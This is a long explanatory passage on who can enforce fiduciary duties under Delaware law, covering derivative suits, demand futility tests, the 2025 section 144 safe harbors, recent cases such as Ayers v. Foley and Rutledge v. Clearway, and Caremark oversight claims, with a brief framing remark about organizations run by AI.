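# Who can enforce fiduciary duties: shareholder suits, attorney general oversight of charities, and organizations run by AI

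## What are fiduciary duties, and what does it take to enforce one?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Trustees owe such duties to a trust's beneficiaries, company directors to the company and its shareholders, and charity directors to the charity and its mission. In the United States these duties come mostly from state law. Delaware is the most important state for business companies because most of the largest American companies are incorporated there. A breach has no legal consequence until someone takes it to court, and only a few people may do so. In Delaware these cases usually go to the Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury.

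### The company and the people in it

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who put money into it. It owns property, signs contracts and brings lawsuits in its own name. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, it lasts indefinitely unless its charter (the founding document filed with the state) sets an end date, and its shareholders are not ordinarily liable for its debts. Shareholders have voting rights and a claim on whatever remains after the company pays its creditors.

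The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts a board of directors, rather than the shareholders, in charge of running the business. Each director must be a natural person, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director with or without cause. The board relies on officers, such as the chief executive, for the daily work.

Directors and officers control money that is not theirs, and fiduciary duties govern how they use it. Hamermesh and Strine (2017), a law professor and Delaware's chief justice at the time, found no reported case in the state that used the word "fiduciary" before 1841, and none that applied it to directors and officers before 1888. Within another fifty years, the Delaware Supreme Court was treating it as settled that directors and officers owe fiduciary duties.

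### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

*Ask a MoFo*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a fiduciary as someone who must act for another's benefit on all matters within the scope of their relationship. A director has two fiduciary duties.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts and deliberate before they decide. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to the state's company law, judges look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Directors need not check everything themselves, because Delaware's corporate code fully protects those who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A director breaches the duty only through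 gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do.

The duty of loyalty forbids directors from pushing the company into an unfair deal from which they profit, taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats, or trading on the company's confidential information. It also requires good faith more broadly. Directors may not cause the company to break the law, even if doing so would be profitable, and must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the rules that apply to its business.

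When a court hears a complaint about a business decision, it starts from the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors decided in good faith, with due information and in the company's interest. While the presumption holds, judges do not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it lost a great deal of money. To overcome it, a plaintiff needs evidence that the directors were grossly negligent, acted in bad faith or had motives other than the interests of the company and its shareholders, according to *The Corporate Guide* by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Hamermesh and Strine give two reasons for this deference. Risk and reward tend to go together in business, so a bad result is weak evidence of a careless decision, and judges with legal training may be poorly placed to tell a careless decision from a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

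The presumption may fail if most of the board has a personal stake in the decision. Traditionally, the directors then had to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. Since 2025, an amended section 144 of the Code has given them easier ways to defend it. A deal between a company and one of its directors is now protected from damages and from court orders aimed at the conflict if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, if disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote, or if it is proved fair. Deals with a controlling shareholder get similar protection, but a buyout of the minority that takes the company private needs both a committee's approval and a shareholder vote unless it is fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments against a shareholder's constitutional challenge in *Rutledge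 v. Clearway Energy Group* on February 27, 2026, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The ruling also covers deals that predated the amendments, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

### Exculpation

A director may owe no damages even for a proven breach of the duty of care, because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporate code allows a company to waive those damages through an exculpation clause in its charter. Delaware enacted the section in 1986. *Cooking Caremark?*, a Louisiana law review commentary, traces it to a crisis in the market for directors' liability insurance after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving a sale of their company without informing themselves properly.

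Much of the later law concerns the clause's limits. It cannot excuse a breach of loyalty, acts in bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or a deal from which the director drew an improper personal benefit. It also protects directors only from paying damages, so a court can still order a careless board to stop or undo an action. A shareholder who wants damages from the directors of a company with such a clause therefore has to show disloyalty or bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness.

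Officers had no such protection until August 1, 2022, and a company's shareholders must approve a change to its charter before its officers get it, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022). The protection is also narrower than the directors' because an officer remains liable for carelessness in any suit "by or in the right of the corporation", meaning one by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf.

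Two further provisions can reduce what directors who face a claim pay themselves. If an outsider sues, the company may reimburse a director who acted in good faith for legal costs, judgments and settlements. In a suit on the company's own behalf, it may reimburse only expenses, and it needs the court's approval to do so if the director has been found liable to the company. The company may also buy insurance for its directors, including against losses it could not lawfully reimburse.

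### Whose claim is it?

Suppose a director takes $1 million from a company. The shareholders lose money only because their shares are now worth less, and if the company gets the $1 million back, their loss is made up too. If they could also sue for their own losses, the director might have to pay twice. The claim therefore belongs to the company, and its board would normally decide whether to bring it.

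That is awkward when the board is the defendant. The law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. In a direct suit, shareholders sue over their own injury and keep what they win.

The law on telling direct claims from derivative ones used to be confused. The present test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, Inc.* (2004). Credit Suisse had agreed to buy the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette and offered its minority shareholders $90 a share in cash. The deal closed 22 days late, and two shareholders sued the directors for the interest lost during the delay. The trial judge reasoned that the delay had hurt all shareholders equally, so nobody had suffered a "special injury" and the claim was at most derivative. On that view, the plaintiffs had lost the right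 to bring it when they gave up their shares.

The Supreme Court threw out the special injury idea, because a wrong can fall on every shareholder equally and still be a wrong to them and not to the company. It replaced it with two questions:

1. Who suffered the alleged harm, the company or the suing shareholders individually?
2. Who would receive the benefit of any recovery or other remedy, the company or the shareholders individually?

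To bring a direct claim, a shareholder must show a breach of a duty owed to shareholders and be able to win without proving any injury to the company. The plaintiffs in *Tooley* sued over a delay in payment. Their claim was not derivative, because the delay had cost the company nothing, but it also failed as a direct claim, because they had no right to be paid by any particular date.

A recent derivative case concerned pay at Tesla. A shareholder alleged that the company's outside directors had granted themselves excessive stock options between 2017 and 2020. The alleged harm was to Tesla, which had issued the options, so the remedy went to Tesla too. According to Justia's summary of the settlement, the directors agreed to return cash, stock and options to the company and to forgo pay for certain years. The Delaware Supreme Court approved the settlement on January 30, 2026, according to Bloomberg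 Government's *Tesla Wins $100 Million Cut in Legal Fees in Board Pay Pact* (2026).

Shareholders of Dell Technologies alleged that a $23.9 billion transaction in 2018 had short-changed them, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Blockbuster $267 Million Legal Fee in Dell Lawsuit* (2024). Their suit was direct because they complained about what they had received for their own stock, and the $1 billion settlement was for them, not Dell. Bloomberg Government's *Dell's $1 Billion Settlement Yields $266.7 Million for Attorneys* (2023) calls it the largest class action settlement in the history of the Court of Chancery.

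Whether a shareholder can sue directly can depend as much on the remedy sought as on the harm. In *Grimes v. Donald*, an earlier case that the *Tooley* court endorsed, a shareholder argued that a board had abdicated its authority through the employment agreements it gave certain officers. On that claim, he asked the court to declare the agreements invalid and sought no damages for the company, so he could bring it directly.

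Whether a suit is derivative or direct matters because a derivative plaintiff carries burdens that a direct plaintiff does not. She must keep her shares throughout the case, get the court's approval for any settlement, and first ask the board to bring the claim itself, unless she can show that asking would be futile. The requirement to keep her shares decided the outcome of *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2021). Minority shareholders alleged that a company had sold new stock to its controlling shareholder for too low a price, which reduced both the value of their holdings and their share of the votes. An older precedent would have let them sue directly, but the court overruled it and held that the claim was derivative. The plaintiffs were by then former shareholders, so they could not pursue the claim, and no court ruled on whether the price had been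 fair. Shareholders typically lose their derivative claims once a merger takes their shares, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Dilution Claims Against a Controller Are Solely Derivative*.

### Organizations with a purpose and no owners

Charities lack even this imperfect arrangement. A nonprofit corporation's directors and officers owe duties of care and loyalty, much as those of a business do, but it has no shareholders. In Delaware it is typically a nonstock corporation, which is supposed to have members. But the Code allows it to deny them a vote, and its acts remain valid even if it has no members. A charitable trust is simpler, with trustees who hold property and must use it for a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty or running a school.

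A nonprofit has a purpose in place of owners. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, nonprofit corporations generally have to spend their revenues and assets on their charitable purposes. If the directors spend the money on something else, *Tooley*'s questions are easy to answer, because the charity suffered the harm and should get the money back. But a charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf, so that task falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

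### Standing, information and incentive

To enforce a fiduciary duty, a person needs standing, information, and an incentive. Standing is the legal right to bring that particular claim to court. Information means knowing enough about what happened to suspect a breach and to plead it in the detail that courts expect. An incentive is a reason to spend the time and money that a lawsuit takes.

Suppose a company's director sells it a warehouse worth $4 million for $6 million, without independent approval. This is a clear breach of the duty of loyalty, and no exculpation clause covers it. A shareholder who sold her 100 shares last month has no standing to sue on the company's behalf, even if she knows everything about the sale. If she still holds her shares but the company never discloses who the seller was, she has standing but doesn't know she has a reason to sue. If she holds her shares and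 knows everything, winning in full would return $2 million to the company, but with a million shares outstanding, her portion would be worth $200. She will sensibly do nothing unless someone else pays her lawyer, so the director keeps the $2 million in this case too.

The same conditions apply to an AI-run organization, meaning one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whoever holds the legal offices. Drift occurs when an organization's conduct gradually departs from its owners' interests or its stated purpose.

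## When can a shareholder sue on a company's behalf?

In Delaware, a shareholder who wants to sue a director on the company's behalf, for example because it overpaid him for a warehouse, must first show that she has the right to do so. Many of these derivative suits end at this stage, before either side has questioned a witness. Unless she has asked the board to sue, her complaint must explain in detail why asking would have been futile. The defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss, which the judge decides based on the complaint and the documents it relies on.

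### Owning the shares

Section 327 of Delaware's corporate code limits derivative suits to people who held stock when the disputed transaction took place, or who later received it by operation of law, as an heir does. The rule keeps people from buying a few shares after a scandal to sue over it. It can also shut out honest investors. Someone who bought shares a week after the warehouse sale could not sue over it, even if the company was still concealing who the seller was.

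A plaintiff must also remain a shareholder until the case ends. The investors in *Brookfield* lost because they did not meet this requirement. In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court recognized two exceptions. A former shareholder may continue the suit if the merger that took her shares was a fraud carried out only to end the suit, or if it merely reorganized the company and left her with the same stake in the business.

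### Creditors of an insolvent company

In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that creditors of an insolvent corporation may bring derivative suits against its directors. These creditors have more reason to sue than the shareholders do. Suppose a company owes $15 million and has $10 million in assets. Its shares are probably worthless, and if a lawsuit brought back $2 million, the creditors would get all of it.

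The foundation in that case had made a deal over radio spectrum licenses with a company that later ran short of money, and it claimed that the company's directors owed fiduciary duties to the foundation itself. The court refused to allow such direct claims by creditors, whether the company is insolvent or only close to it. Creditors can protect themselves by contract, and the directors of a failing company need to bargain hard with each of them for the company's benefit. That would be difficult if each creditor could sue the directors for breaching a fiduciary duty to it.

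The Court of Chancery later held, in *Quadrant Structured Products v. Vertin* (2015), that the company must be insolvent when the creditor sues but need not stay insolvent. Creditors of a limited liability company have no right to bring derivative suits, because the Delaware Supreme Court read the statute for those companies as allowing only members and people assigned a member's interest to bring them (*CML V v. Bax*, 2011). If a company enters bankruptcy, its claims against directors become part of the bankruptcy estate, and whoever runs the estate normally decides whether to pursue them.

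### Why the board gets the first say

The rule that a shareholder must ask the board first is called the demand requirement. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Ayers v. Foley*, explained it as a way to preserve the board's authority over the company, including the power to decide whether to sue. The rule also has practical reasons, since a suit may cost more than it brings in or provoke a counterclaim, and the board may be able to get the money back without going to court.

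A demand is usually a letter that sets out the alleged wrong and asks the board to act. The board may then sue, negotiate or refuse. If it refuses, the business judgment rule protects that decision like any other. The shareholder can then go on only by pleading specific facts that show the directors acted in bad faith or failed to investigate properly.

A shareholder who makes a demand also gives up the argument that demand would have been futile. In *Spiegel v. Buntrock* (1990), a Waste Management shareholder alleged insider trading by people at the company and made a demand, which the board investigated and refused. The Delaware Supreme Court held that by making the demand he had conceded that a majority of the board was independent enough to consider it, so the only remaining question was whether the board had handled the refusal properly.

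The same court applied the concession broadly in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). The shareholder could bring his abdication claim directly, but he had also sent the board a demand about the employment agreements. The court held that he could not then plead futility for other claims arising from those agreements by changing his legal theory. He could still argue that the board, though it appeared independent, had not acted independently when it refused the demand.

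Shareholders' lawyers in Delaware therefore seldom make a demand and instead plead that it would have been futile. Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 requires them to plead this with particularity, meaning with specific facts about each director. They must do so without discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The plaintiff in *Ayers* relied in part on documents he had obtained by using his right to inspect company records. A complaint that passes Rule 23.1 must still state a valid claim under Rule 12(b)(6), which is easier because the judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win on the facts alleged.

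### From *Aronson* to *Zuckerberg*

The modern law of demand futility began with *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), in which a shareholder of Meyers Parking System challenged an employment contract for Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47 percent of the stock. The shareholder argued that demand was futile because Fink had chosen every director. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a judge should excuse demand if the facts alleged in the complaint created a reasonable doubt that the directors were disinterested and independent, or that the decision was otherwise a valid exercise of business judgment. The complaint failed both tests. The court reasoned that directors do not lose their independence merely because a large shareholder put them on the board.

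The *Aronson* test assumes that the directors who would receive the demand made the decision being challenged. But in *Rales v. Blasband* (1993), a shareholder of Danaher sued over investments made by a subsidiary's board. The court therefore asked only whether, on the day the complaint was filed, Danaher's board could have judged a demand independently and without a personal stake. Courts came to use the *Rales* test when most of the board had changed since the decision, and when the suit challenged a failure to act rather than a decision.

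However, boards change one seat at a time and some directors abstain from votes, so a board could partly fit each test. The Delaware Supreme Court combined the tests in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had planned to reclassify its shares so that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could reduce his holding while keeping voting control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan. Facebook spent $21.8 million defending that suit and paid another $68.7 million in the settlement, according to Goodwin's *United Food's "New" Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021). A pension fund then brought a derivative suit, without making a demand, to recover the money from the directors who had approved the plan.

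The Supreme Court adopted a test that the Court of Chancery had devised in the same case. A judge now asks three questions about each director who was on the board when the suit began:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood of liability?

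If the answer to any question is yes for at least half of the directors, the court excuses demand.

The pension fund argued that the directors had been careless, and that under the second part of *Aronson* a careless decision was enough to excuse demand. When the court decided *Aronson* in 1984, Delaware did not yet allow exculpation clauses like the one in Facebook's charter. Directors who made a grossly careless decision faced real liability, so the quality of the decision was a fair guide to whether they could judge a suit over it. Once exculpation became common, this was no longer a good test, because directors who are protected from paying damages for carelessness have little to fear from the suit. In the Facebook case, the court concluded that claims covered by an exculpation clause do not count toward futility.

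Facebook had nine directors, so the fund had to give the court enough reason to doubt that five of them could judge a demand fairly. On appeal, the court examined Reed Hastings, Peter Thiel and Erskine Bowles, found that the complaint did not raise enough doubt about any of the three, and affirmed the dismissal. The earlier cases remain useful for deciding who is independent, and *Ayers* still cites both *Aronson* and *Rales*-era decisions on that question.

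### Counting directors

Suppose the company that paid $6 million for a $4 million warehouse in the earlier example has nine directors and an exculpation clause, and a shareholder files a complaint alleging the following facts.

| Director | What the complaint alleges | Does the director count toward futility? |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Sold the warehouse to the company | Yes, under question 1 |
| Baker | Knew the true value and hid the appraisal from the board | Yes, under question 2 |
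| Clark | Is Adams's sister | Yes, under question 3 |
| Diaz | Earns his living at another company that Adams controls | Yes, under question 3 |
| Evans | Voted for the purchase without reading anything | No, because the clause covers carelessness |
| Foster | Belongs to the same golf club as Adams | No |
| Green, Hall and Irwin | Joined the board after the purchase | No |

Four yeses are too few because four is less than half of nine. The other five directors could still consider a demand fairly and outvote those four. The judge would dismiss the suit even though Adams has plainly taken $2 million from the company, and nobody would rule on whether the sale was lawful.

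Suppose the shareholder then finds an email showing that Evans had seen the appraisal and voted for the purchase anyway, as a favor to Adams. That is bad faith, which the clause does not cover, so Evans now counts under question 2. That makes five of nine, more than half, so the court excuses demand. Adams surely faces liability too, but he still counts only once.

Five conflicted directors would also be enough if the board had a tenth member, Jones, who had no connection to Adams. The five impartial directors could not carry a vote to sue if the other five opposed it, because a tie defeats the motion.

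### Who counts as independent?

Adams's sister is an easy case, but most disputes are about friends, former bosses and business partners. Delaware judges presume that directors are independent, so a shareholder has to give specific facts suggesting that a director would find it hard to judge the other person's conduct impartially. The judge considers those facts together.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that a director's long debt of gratitude to the family running a company was enough to cast doubt on his independence. The Kruse family ran Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. W. J. Rankin, one of its directors, had worked there for almost three decades and risen to chief financial officer under the family's leadership. The Kruses had also helped raise money for a local college, which named a building after him. The trial judge had thought Rankin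 independent, partly because he had once voted against Paul Kruse, the chief executive, on whether to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed, because voting against someone on a question of governance is easier than voting to sue him. The plaintiff had been one director short on a fifteen-member board, and the ruling on Rankin supplied the last one needed.

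*Beam v. Stewart* (2004) reached the opposite result. Martha Stewart controlled the company that bore her name. A shareholder sued her for harming it by selling shares in another company, ImClone, which had led to a criminal investigation. To proceed, the shareholder had to raise a reasonable doubt about the impartiality of three of the six directors. Stewart and the company's president counted as two. For the third, the shareholder argued that other directors moved in Stewart's social circles, attended the same weddings and had described themselves as her friends. The court held that the complaint did not show a relationship so close that a director would risk their own reputation rather than lose the friendship.

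Whether a shareholder can sue can depend on what they can find out about directors' private lives. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a director of the games company Zynga as too close to its founder because she and her husband owned a private plane with him. The judges thought that few people would share a plane unless they were close friends. A plaintiff who had read only the company's annual filings might never have learned about the plane.

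### The presumption for directors of listed companies

Delaware made this argument harder for shareholders on March 25, 2025, when it enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which amended section 144 of the corporate code. The law firm Cooley describes the bill as an effort to win back companies that were considering incorporation elsewhere after recent court decisions. The bill created safe harbors for conflicted deals and a heightened presumption for directors of companies listed on a stock exchange. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, a court presumes that he is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship.

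*Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, 2026, was the first case to interpret this provision. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurance company, had given its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in stock to keep him for another three years. He had asked for $60 million. Ayers sued derivatively over the grant and over the pay the directors had awarded themselves.

Ayers had to disqualify six of the board's eleven directors. Foley counted as one, and Ayers conceded that five others were independent of Foley, so he had to disqualify all of the remaining five. Will held that he had failed with three of them and did not rule on the other two. According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, Ayers's allegations included shared service on the boards of companies connected to Foley, ten years of directors' fees, and minority stakes alongside Foley in professional sports teams,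 among them the Vegas Golden Knights. Ayers argued that co-owning a team was a rare and prestigious opportunity, but Will saw no legal difference between a sports team and any other private investment.

She read "substantial" as referring to the weight of the facts, not their number, so many minor connections are not enough. Her more contested holding is that the presumption applies to demand futility at all. Section 144 mainly governs when a court may grant a remedy for a conflicted deal, and it does not mention Rule 23.1. Will reasoned that legislators had expressly limited the reach of other parts of the section but not this one. She added that without the presumption, a plaintiff might find it easier to plead a conflict under Rule 23.1 than under Rule 12(b)(6), although Rule 23.1 is supposed to be stricter.

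*Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness* (Ervine, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, saw merit in arguments for and against applying section 144's presumption to decisions about suing. Section 144 uses different terms from the cases on demand, but a decision not to sue is itself a board decision that may be conflicted. It would also be odd for a director to be independent enough to approve a deal but not to decide whether to sue over it. If that reasoning holds, the rest of section 144's procedures might apply to decisions about lawsuits too.

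The presumption can put plaintiffs at a disadvantage because the board's finding may not have to address the ties they are challenging. Under the text of section 144, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the board must find that a director is independent of the company and, if the deal involves a controlling shareholder, of that shareholder. Foley owned 3.6 percent of the stock, and Ayers did not claim that Foley controlled the company. The board's finding that nine directors were independent of Fidelity therefore gave them a heightened presumption in a dispute about their ties to Foley. *Ayers* is a trial court's decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court could read the provision more narrowly.

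### What the safe harbors leave to sue over

SB 21 still allows suits over conflicted deals but gives defendants several ways to defeat them. In *Ayers*, Will explained that a deal approved by disinterested directors can lose its safe harbor through gross negligence, but an exculpation clause still protects the directors from damages. A shareholder who wants to disqualify those directors because they face liability must therefore plead bad faith. Will found none at Fidelity, where one committee had negotiated the grant down by $10 million and a second had reviewed it with outside advice.

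Directors' own pay is easier to challenge. Fidelity's directors could not be disinterested in awards to themselves, and shareholders had not approved the amounts, so the defendants had to justify the awards as fair. According to Sidley, the complaint alleged that the directors' pay was 21 to 67 percent above the median at comparable companies, while Fidelity lagged on revenue and profit. Those allegations were enough to survive the motion to dismiss. The fiduciary claim went ahead only against the committee members who approved the pay, but every director who kept the money faced a claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks the return of a benefit that would be unfair to keep.

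Shareholders can also challenge a deal if the board skips the required steps or carries them out improperly. Will (2026), in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, considered the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener company. Shareholders brought a class action over the price of their own shares rather than a derivative suit, but the same safe harbors applied. The facts below come from the complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

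Michael Franklin, the chief executive, secretly sent confidential financial information to his father's investment firm, including a document that valued the company at $9.73 a share when the stock traded at $3.84. A company belonging to his father, Martin Franklin, then bought more stock and offered $4.00 a share for the rest. The board asked Michael to promise in writing to stay out of the sale and keep the company's information confidential, and put him on leave when he refused. He still received board papers later and attended a meeting with an update on the bid. The committee handling the sale kept minutes for two of its twenty meetings. Before the shareholder vote, the company sent out a proxy statement saying that Michael had received no information from the company about the process. Shareholders then accepted $4.875 a share.

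Will found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent and that the shareholders had voted on false information, so neither approval could provide a safe harbor at that stage. She nevertheless dismissed all but two of the directors, because the company's exculpation clause still protected them and the complaint did not allege bad faith. That left Michael Franklin and Irwin Simon, the executive chairman, who had secretly arranged a $1.4 million consulting contract for himself. A plaintiff who defeats the safe harbor may therefore still be unable to hold most of the board liable.

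Section 144 also expressly preserves some challenges. A shareholder can still ask a court to block or undo a deal that broke the company's charter or bylaws, or that the board did not authorize as the corporate code requires. Courts can still review takeover defenses, issue orders against them, and hear claims that someone knowingly helped a director breach a duty. Claims that don't involve insider deals, such as an oversight claim over unsafe food, fall outside the safe harbors.

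Claims against powerful shareholders are narrower than they were. A controlling shareholder is now someone who holds a majority of the votes, has the right to elect a majority of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes along with managerial authority and influence equivalent to majority control. Courts could previously find that someone with a smaller stake had controlled a particular deal, and some lawyers argued that they still could whenever a deal fell outside the safe harbor. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's remarks in *Rutledge* suggest otherwise, though the question was not before the court. Controlling shareholders also no longer owe damages for mere carelessness, even if the charter has no exculpation clause.

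### *Rutledge v. Clearway*

*Rutledge* began with an asset purchase that Clearway Energy completed with its majority shareholder in April 2024, according to the order in which the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) sent the case to the Supreme Court. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, but shareholders did not vote on it. The Delaware Supreme Court had stated that same month, in a case about Match Group, that the law then required both approvals for such a deal to escape review for fairness. Under SB 21, either one is enough unless the deal takes the company private.

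Even the rule for going-private deals is now looser, a "watered-down version" of the earlier requirements according to a note on Open Casebook, a site that hosts law school texts. A controlling shareholder once had to commit to a committee and a shareholder vote before bargaining over price began. Now the deal only has to be conditional on the vote by the time it reaches the shareholders.

Rutledge filed his derivative suit on May 6, 2025, about six weeks after SB 21 became law. The amendments applied to older deals unless someone had sued over them by February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced. He argued that the legislature had violated the state constitution in two ways.

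Rutledge first argued that a law forbidding the Court of Chancery to award damages or other relief reduced its jurisdiction in a way that *DuPont v. DuPont* (1951) prohibits. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the legislature could not reduce Chancery's traditional jurisdiction over equity, the body of law from which fiduciary duties come, unless another court could provide an equivalent remedy. The defendants and Delaware's governor, who joined the case to defend the law, replied that SB 21 changed only the standard by which Chancery reviews a deal.

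The Supreme Court agreed with them in a unanimous opinion by Justice Traynor, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports. The statute in *DuPont* had moved a whole class of cases to the Family Court, whereas Rutledge's claim was still before the Court of Chancery. The justices also compared SB 21 to the law on exculpation clauses, which likewise removes a remedy but not the court's jurisdiction. The distinction is sound as a matter of jurisdiction, but it does little for a shareholder whose claim meets the safe harbor, because the court can hear her case without being able to grant her any relief.

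Rutledge also argued that his claim already belonged to him when the law changed, so the legislature could not take it away. According to Cooley, the court thought it "highly questionable" that he had such a right and saw his interest as closer to an expectation that the old law would continue. Even if he had the right, the law only had to be reasonably connected to a legitimate aim, and regulating corporations was one. He could still try to show that the committee's approval had not met the safe harbor's conditions.

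### Other ways to screen derivative suits

More than twenty states avoid the argument over futility by requiring a demand in every case. Most of these universal demand laws follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template written by a committee of the American Bar Association. A shareholder must send a written demand, then wait 90 days before suing unless the board refuses sooner or the delay would cause the company irreparable harm. Texas, where Tesla moved its incorporation in 2024, has a similar rule.

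A universal demand law requires every shareholder to ask the board to act before suing, so making a demand concedes nothing about the board's independence. Courts examine independence later, if the board refuses and the shareholder sues. Under the Model Act, the court must dismiss the suit if independent directors decided in good faith, after a reasonable inquiry, that it was not in the company's interest. If a majority of the board was independent, the shareholder must prove that the decision did not meet this standard. Otherwise, the company must prove that it did.

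In England and Wales, a shareholder suing under the Companies Act 2006 files her claim and then needs a judge's permission to continue it. The judge first checks whether her papers show a plausible case, and may then hear from the company. The court must refuse permission if a director seeking to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the company has validly authorized or ratified the conduct. The board's refusal to sue is one of several factors the court considers. The shareholder need not have owned her shares when the wrong occurred, and the Act voids any clause that exempts directors from liability for negligence. A claim against Evans for approving the warehouse purchase unread could therefore succeed there.

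## Can a board be sued for failing to watch?

Directors can be liable for failing to watch over a company, but only if they knew they were not doing their job. Shareholders need this kind of claim, called an oversight claim, because a company can lose a lot of money without any insider profiting. Suppose the managers of a trucking company gradually stop enforcing the federal limits on drivers' hours. Profits rise for a few years, until an exhausted driver causes a fatal crash and the company pays $30 million in damages and fines. No director sold the company anything, so shareholders have no conflicted deal to challenge. The board never voted on drivers' hours, and if it was merely careless, an exculpation clause protects the directors from damages. The shareholders can still bring an oversight claim, which alleges that directors in bad faith failed to set up monitoring or ignored warnings.

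### The two forms of the claim

Lawyers call a suit against directors for failing to oversee their company a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors who sent it patients, and shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings legal problems to their attention, but warned that a claim that they failed to do so might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

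The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors can breach their duty of oversight in two ways:

1. They utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from learning about problems that need their attention.

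Shareholders who accuse a board of failing to monitor usually point to red flags, meaning warnings that the directors received and ignored. AmSouth's shareholders lost because they could not identify any red flag and the bank had a reasonable reporting system.

Under either form, the directors must have known that they were not meeting their obligations. *Stone* treats an oversight failure as disloyalty, because directors who knowingly neglect their job are not acting in good faith. Even gross negligence is not enough, according to Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the more recent of her two Boeing oversight decisions. A trucking director who never thought to ask about drivers' hours has been careless. If she suspected that managers were ignoring the limits and kept the subject off the agenda because deliveries were going well, she has acted in bad faith, and the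 exculpation clause does not protect her.

Directors rarely put their motives in writing, so judges have to infer them. If a board made no effort to monitor something essential to the business, a judge can infer that the directors knew they were neglecting it. If the board did have a monitoring system, a warning must have been so clear that ignoring it implies that the directors consciously disregarded their duty.

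### Proving bad faith at the start

Oversight claims are normally derivative, so a shareholder who sues without first making a demand on the board has to show that the demand would have been futile. Usually no insider has profited, so she has to argue that the directors themselves face a substantial likelihood of liability. To decide whether the suit can proceed, the judge therefore has to consider, before discovery, whether the directors probably acted in bad faith.

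Suppose the trucking company has nine directors, and five of them read a report that drivers were routinely breaking the limits and did nothing. If the shareholder can plead this in detail, the court will excuse demand. But if one of the five retires before she sues and an outsider takes the seat, only four of the nine current directors face liability. Unless another director is too close to one of the five, the judge will dismiss her suit, even though her evidence against the five hasn't changed. This is a particular problem with drift, because a board may have several new members by the time anyone notices it.

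### Blue Bell and the first Boeing case

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the ice cream maker Blue Bell and also allowed an oversight claim to go forward. A listeria outbreak in early 2015 had killed three people and forced Blue Bell to recall all its products, stop production at all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workers. According to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, scheduled no regular meetings to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it.

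The Court of Chancery had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, when the legal test was only whether they existed. The Supreme Court reversed. Blue Bell's managers had to comply with food safety regulations, but that did not show the board was monitoring anything. The directors only had to try, and if the complaint was right, they had "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) emphasizes that the facts were unusually bad.

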